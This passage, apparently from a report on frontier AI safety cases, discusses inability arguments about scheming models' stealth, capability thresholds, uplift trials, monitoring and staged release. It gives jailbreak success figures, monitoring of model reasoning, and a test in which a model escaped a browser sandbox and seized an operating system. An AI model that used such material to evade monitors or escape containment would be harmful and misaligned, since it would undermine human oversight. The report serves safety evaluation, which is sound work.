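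The review by Barrett and colleagues took six people about four person-months in total. The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the chosen tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They also disputed the premise that severe harm requires stealth. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. In 2024, one bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. These accidents show that one accepted change can cause enormous damage without stealth, though not that a scheming model could cause such damage on purpose.

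Google DeepMind acknowledged important weaknesses in its inability case but said the case would hold in the near future. The reviewers replied that the company had neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. They could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had meant it as research, and they judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. That standard may be too strict for a research exercise, but a developer that wants to rely on an inability case has to meet it.

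Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to the whole approach. An aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument that it is safe. They say that safety cases for AI tend to begin with a finished system and rely on the developer having found nothing wrong with it. Their criticism is sound, but it is hard to act on because developers do not build specific capabilities into a model and often discover them only by testing.

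### Treat the threshold as reached

When a developer can't show that a system is below a threshold, it can act as if the system were above it. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. The company's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, define a "High" cybersecurity capability as one that removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level but could not rule it out.

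OpenAI studied past attacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It chose a test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI calls success on all three "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability, so failing any one test counted against High, but passing all three left the question open. The weakness of this approach is that a new kind of attack might not require all three skills.

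The pass marks also made the decision depend on small differences. OpenAI had judged the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, not consistent enough for High. On CVE-Bench, the test for consistency, that model scored 87% and the new one scored 90%. Each model had three attempts at each of 34 challenges, so the difference is about 3 successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be due to chance.

An outside evaluation supports the view that OpenAI was being cautious. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that GPT-5.3-Codex did well on separate, clearly defined tasks but completed none of the end-to-end scenarios in CyScenarioBench. This doesn't prove the caution was unnecessary, because those failures don't show an upper limit on the model's abilities either.

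With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI later replaced its doubt with evidence. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" capability, the level above High. Such a model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

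Astra then scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a system can exploit known flaws. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

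### The cost of a false alarm

Treating the threshold as reached is worthwhile if the expected loss from missing a dangerous system exceeds the expected loss from unnecessary safeguards. In the earlier example, the evaluator was about 76% sure of her limit, which leaves a chance of up to 24% that the system is above it. At 24%, extra safeguards are worthwhile if a miss would be more than about 3.2 times as bad as a false alarm (0.76/0.24).

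How disruptive a false alarm is depends on the safeguards it triggers. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says monitors send suspicious requests to a less capable model, which the company expected to affect very little of its traffic. The rules are much stricter at the Critical level, where OpenAI has committed to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A developer that can't rule out the Critical level may therefore lose weeks of work even if its model lacks the capability.

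False alarms also disrupt users' work. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including network defense. Suppose one session in 10,000 is an attack, and a monitor stops 95% of attacks and 1% of legitimate sessions. It will interrupt about 105 legitimate sessions for every attack it stops. If the developer responds by making the monitor less sensitive, more attacks will get through.

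### How good the substitute evidence is

When automated tests are no longer conclusive, developers turn to experts, staff surveys and trials with human participants. Experts can prove that a capability exists by getting the system to use it, as Astra's assessors did. If they fail, the capability may still exist, because all the earlier doubts about elicitation apply to experts too.

A comparison with experts is only as reliable as the group of experts tested. For one of its tests of troubleshooting in biology, OpenAI uses the 80th percentile of 12 scientists' scores, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold. With so few scientists, that figure depends on the scores of two or three of them. OpenAI does guard against the common error of underestimating a model because it refuses to answer, by counting refusals as correct when deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold.

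Staff surveys are even weaker. METR considered Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity very weak evidence, and people who build a system also have a stake in the results.

A human uplift trial measures how much a system helps people do something harmful, usually with a safe task in place of the real one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends comparing three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI system alone, and people with both the tools and the system. The uplift is the success rate of people with the system divided by that of people without it. The paper recommends trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that matters, for instance a factor of five. Detecting a fivefold uplift takes about 76 people in each group if 5% succeed without the system, and about 470 if 1% do.

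Existing trials often fall short of this. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* found that studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had too few participants, lacked comparison groups or used inconsistent methods. Small trials can also exaggerate the danger. If the true success rate without AI help is 5%, there is a 36% chance that nobody in an unaided group of 20 will succeed. A single success in the aided group would then make the measured uplift infinite. Large trials can take months, so the model tested may be out of date by the time the results arrive.

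When developers rely on such evidence, critics can say that their reports don't support their conclusions. A common complaint is that developers publish high scores and a reassuring verdict without saying what score would have changed the verdict. OpenAI partly answers this in its GPT-5.3-Codex report by listing the limits of each test and explaining why earlier models had not qualified as High. But the company's leadership and internal safety group also weighed "other relevant evidence" when they cleared those models, and outsiders can't judge those decisions because they haven't seen that evidence.

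### Release in stages

A developer can limit the harm from misjudging a system by releasing it to a few users first. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. The general release, on 3 September, came with stricter refusals and automatic monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions.

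Each of these protections is incomplete. Astra refused 91.5% of requests when OpenAI tested ways to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, each with an 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would still have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. The developer therefore has to look for patterns across conversations and accounts as well as judge each request.

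The rule of three, a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the incident rate, also shows how fast a release can grow. If n sessions pass without an incident and the next stage has ten times as many, the developer should be prepared for an average of up to 30 incidents. If the next stage is twice as large, the figure is 6. These figures don't depend on the size of the first stage, so before deciding how much to expand, the developer has to decide how many incidents it could tolerate.

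This calculation assumes that the monitors detect every incident and that later users behave like the first ones. If the monitors detect only half, both figures double. Vetted testers are also unlikely to behave like criminals, so a first stage with no detected incidents is little evidence about deliberate misuse.

The developer must also be able to act on what it finds. Goemans and colleagues call for written procedures for revising the safety case and for taking the system offline in an emergency. They note that harm may spread before anyone can respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Staged release doesn't work once a model's weights are public.

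### Write down what the result covers

Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and have outside experts review them. They want development to stop if the justifications are inadequate. This rule would be severe, because they think many of the assumptions can't currently be justified. But publishing the assumptions takes little effort and is useful even without this rule.

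The decision-maker also has to understand the result. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) suggest that decision-makers record what they have not understood and whether it matters. The researchers have not yet tested whether this method works in practice.

An expiry date keeps people from relying on a result after conditions have changed. At the fastest pace considered earlier, a successor to the evaluator's system could reach her 1% limit in eight weeks, so she might choose that as the longest period for which her result is valid. Her full statement could read:

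> We finished testing this version of the model on 1 October 2026, using a copy trained to comply with harmful requests, in the scaffold described in the appendix. One agent made 300 separate attempts at a 20-step attack on one practice network without active defenders. Each attempt had a limit of 50 million tokens, and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent, we are 95% confident that the success rate under these conditions is below 1%. The token limit ended 210 runs, and the number of steps completed was still rising with the token budget, so the 1% upper limit does not apply to longer runs. We spent $50,000 and three months on elicitation. We think there is an 80% chance that we did at least as well as a criminal group with the same resources would, so we are about 76% sure that the 1% limit holds for such a group using the same token budget. We did not test other networks, teams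 of agents, or attackers who know of undisclosed software flaws. Because a missed danger would do far more harm than unnecessary safeguards, we recommend treating the threshold as reached. This result expires on 26 November 2026, or sooner if the model, its tools or its token limit changes, if someone publishes a method that gets the model further through the task, or if monitoring finds a successful attack of this kind.
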